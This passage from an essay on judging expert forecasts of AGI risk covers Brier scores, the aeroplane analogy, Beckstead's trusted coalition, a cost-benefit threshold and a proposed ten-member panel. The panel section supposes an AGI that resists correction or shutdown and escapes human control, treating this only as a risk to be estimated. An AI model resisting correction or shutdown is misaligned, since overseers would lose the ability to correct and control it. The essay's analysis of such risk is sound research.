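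Narayanan and Kapoor identify another problem with using track records to judge estimates of rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of questions, and by very little. They calculate that reliably telling the two apart with the Brier score would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

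Their figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions about very unlikely events, the first would score better on almost every one. Organisers could therefore catch someone who habitually exaggerates small risks, but a forecaster who wrongly answered zero every time would also score well.

### The aeroplane argument

People who want precautions against AGI often argue by analogy that if 30% of experts said an aeroplane would explode and 70% said it wouldn't, nobody would dismiss the risk for lack of consensus and board it.

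The argument doesn't require much trust in the 30%. A passenger who gives them only a 1% chance of being right should still stay off, because fewer than one commercial flight in a million ends in a fatal crash and she can take another plane. Noetel (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. He reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards and that, on expert assessments, current AI development is 4,000 times riskier than those standards allow. Even if those assessments exaggerated the risk eightfold, it would still be 500 times riskier.

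But the argument assumes that the experts are like aircraft engineers. Engineers have examined both planes that failed and planes that didn't, and they approve most of the planes they inspect, so their warning is evidence that a plane is unsafe. If the 30% belonged to a club for people afraid of flying, they might say the same about every plane, and the passenger would learn nothing from their warning. Experts on AGI are somewhere in between. They have inspected present systems and found real faults, but nobody has inspected an AGI.

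The 30% figure also probably depends on who is asked, since Müller and Bostrom's groups differed. AI researchers have mostly given probabilities rather than verdicts.

The analogy also understates the downside of caution. The passenger who stays off loses a few hours, but people who do without AGI might lose cures for diseases. Staying off also protects her whatever the other passengers do, whereas a country that refuses to build AGI is still exposed to AGI built elsewhere. The argument therefore supports an inspection much better than a permanent ban.

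### Beckstead's coalition

Beckstead proposes that someone who can't identify the experts start by believing what "a broad coalition of trustworthy people" would believe if they had her evidence and were trying to be accurate. The coalition's members need signs of good judgement that many people would accept, such as scientific achievement or success in business. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. He warns against choosing people she personally finds impressive, because they tend to share her blind spots.

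The coalition only has to be right more often than the person relying on it. She may depart from its current opinion if she has evidence that would persuade its members, and she can test this by trying to persuade some of them. Beckstead applied this standard to his own circle, effective altruists. He thought the coalition would take them more seriously if it knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of their unusual views.

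The method has some problems when applied to AGI. Trustworthy people would defer to physicists about physics, but before deferring to anyone about AGI they would have to decide who the experts are, which is the question the method is supposed to answer. Beckstead also expects people to try hardest to be accurate when they would soon suffer for being wrong, but a wrong forecast about 2070 won't harm the forecaster any time soon.

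The coalition's opinion can also change quickly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls when claiming that human-level AI might arrive before 2050 was bold. One 2016 post took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of it arriving by 2036 was more than 10%. Under Beckstead's method, someone with good evidence in 2016 could have departed from common opinion, but they would have had to explain why others should agree. That makes the method a useful check on overconfidence, though it won't produce a reliable date or probability.

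### The view that nobody qualifies

Karnofsky thinks there is no field of experts on these questions. His forecasts drew on AI, neuroscience, economics, history, philosophy and probability, and no job or credential covers them all. He compares relying only on AI researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting is a different activity. He also doubts that such work belongs in a university department, as he thinks it is more like predicting an election than studying political science.

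Karnofsky nevertheless rejects waiting for a consensus, for three reasons. First, AGI might arrive before a field of experts exists. Second, taking the hypothesis seriously gives critics more reason to look for its flaws. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a popular hypothesis attracts believers as well as critics. Third, someone who always waits for consensus will never notice an important problem early. That argument could excuse belief in many alarming claims, so Karnofsky applies it only after someone has investigated a claim as far as is practical.

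Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Forecasters of asteroid strikes have past cases and well-understood physics, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither and must rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, estimates near the top of the AI specialists' range were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the superforecasters' range.

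Their main objection is political. They argue that a government must give people reasons for limiting their freedom, and that a number nobody can justify doesn't qualify. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record, and they want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and that it would make matters worse. Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can inform policy and let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has an interest too.

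People must still make decisions about AGI, whether or not anyone is qualified to predict its future. Beckstead points out that someone who suspends judgement still acts as if some range of estimates were right. A government that does nothing about AGI, for example, is acting as if the risk were too small to justify intervening.

It may not need a precise estimate, though. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a policy removes and *C* the policy's cost, including any benefits of AI it gives up, then the policy is worth having when

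*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. A rule that costs $50 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.5%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and AI specialists put it at 12%, so the rule is worth having on either estimate. A ban that costs $5 trillion and removes all of the risk is worth having if the chance is above 5%, which is true on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. The choice of experts therefore matters most for expensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that both estimates might be far too high, in which case even the cheap rule would not be worth having.

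### A panel of ten

Suppose a government asks, "If a company builds AGI by 2035, what is the chance that by 2045 people will be unable to shut it down or correct it?" The answer depends on how the system behaves and on how companies and governments respond, so no single profession can supply it. A panel of ten might look like this:

| Seat | Reason for the seat | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
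| Engineer who trains models at a leading AI company | Knows the newest models and training methods | Loyalty to the company |
| Researcher who tests models for an outside body | Can check the engineer's claims and has seen models misbehave | May have joined because of fears about AI |
| Academic who doubts that AGI would resist control | Will look for weak technical premises | Has a public position to defend |
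| Computer security specialist | Knows how intruders escape containment and how defenders stop them | Used to human attackers |
| Data-centre manager | Knows who can switch off which machines, and how fast | Knows only present equipment |
| Economist who studies how firms adopt technology | Can judge how much control firms would hand to AI | Relies on past technologies |
| Historian of arms control | Knows when rivals have managed to slow down together | Past weapons did not act on their own |
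| Philosopher who specialises in analysing arguments | Can define "unable to correct it" and find missing steps | No special skill at estimating probabilities |
| Nuclear safety analyst | Estimates the risk of accidents that have never happened | Reactors are better understood than AGI |
| Superforecaster with no career in AI | Has a record of turning mixed evidence into probabilities | The record covers short-run questions |

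Unlike the EU's scientific panel, this panel doesn't exclude people who work for AI companies. The organisers should instead choose people with opposing interests, and limit how many come from the same community or depend on the same funder. Having a stake in the outcome isn't enough to qualify someone for the panel.

Each panel member should write down an estimate before hearing the others, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway the rest. They should also estimate the separate steps: that the system resists correction, that it has the means to succeed, and that people fail to stop it in time. One member might put these at 40%, 50% and 10%, and another at 5%, 50% and 80%. Both get an overall chance of 2%, but the first thinks the system may well resist and people would probably stop it, while the second thinks it probably won't resist but people would probably fail to stop it if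 it did. If the panel published only its average, the government would think the two agreed.
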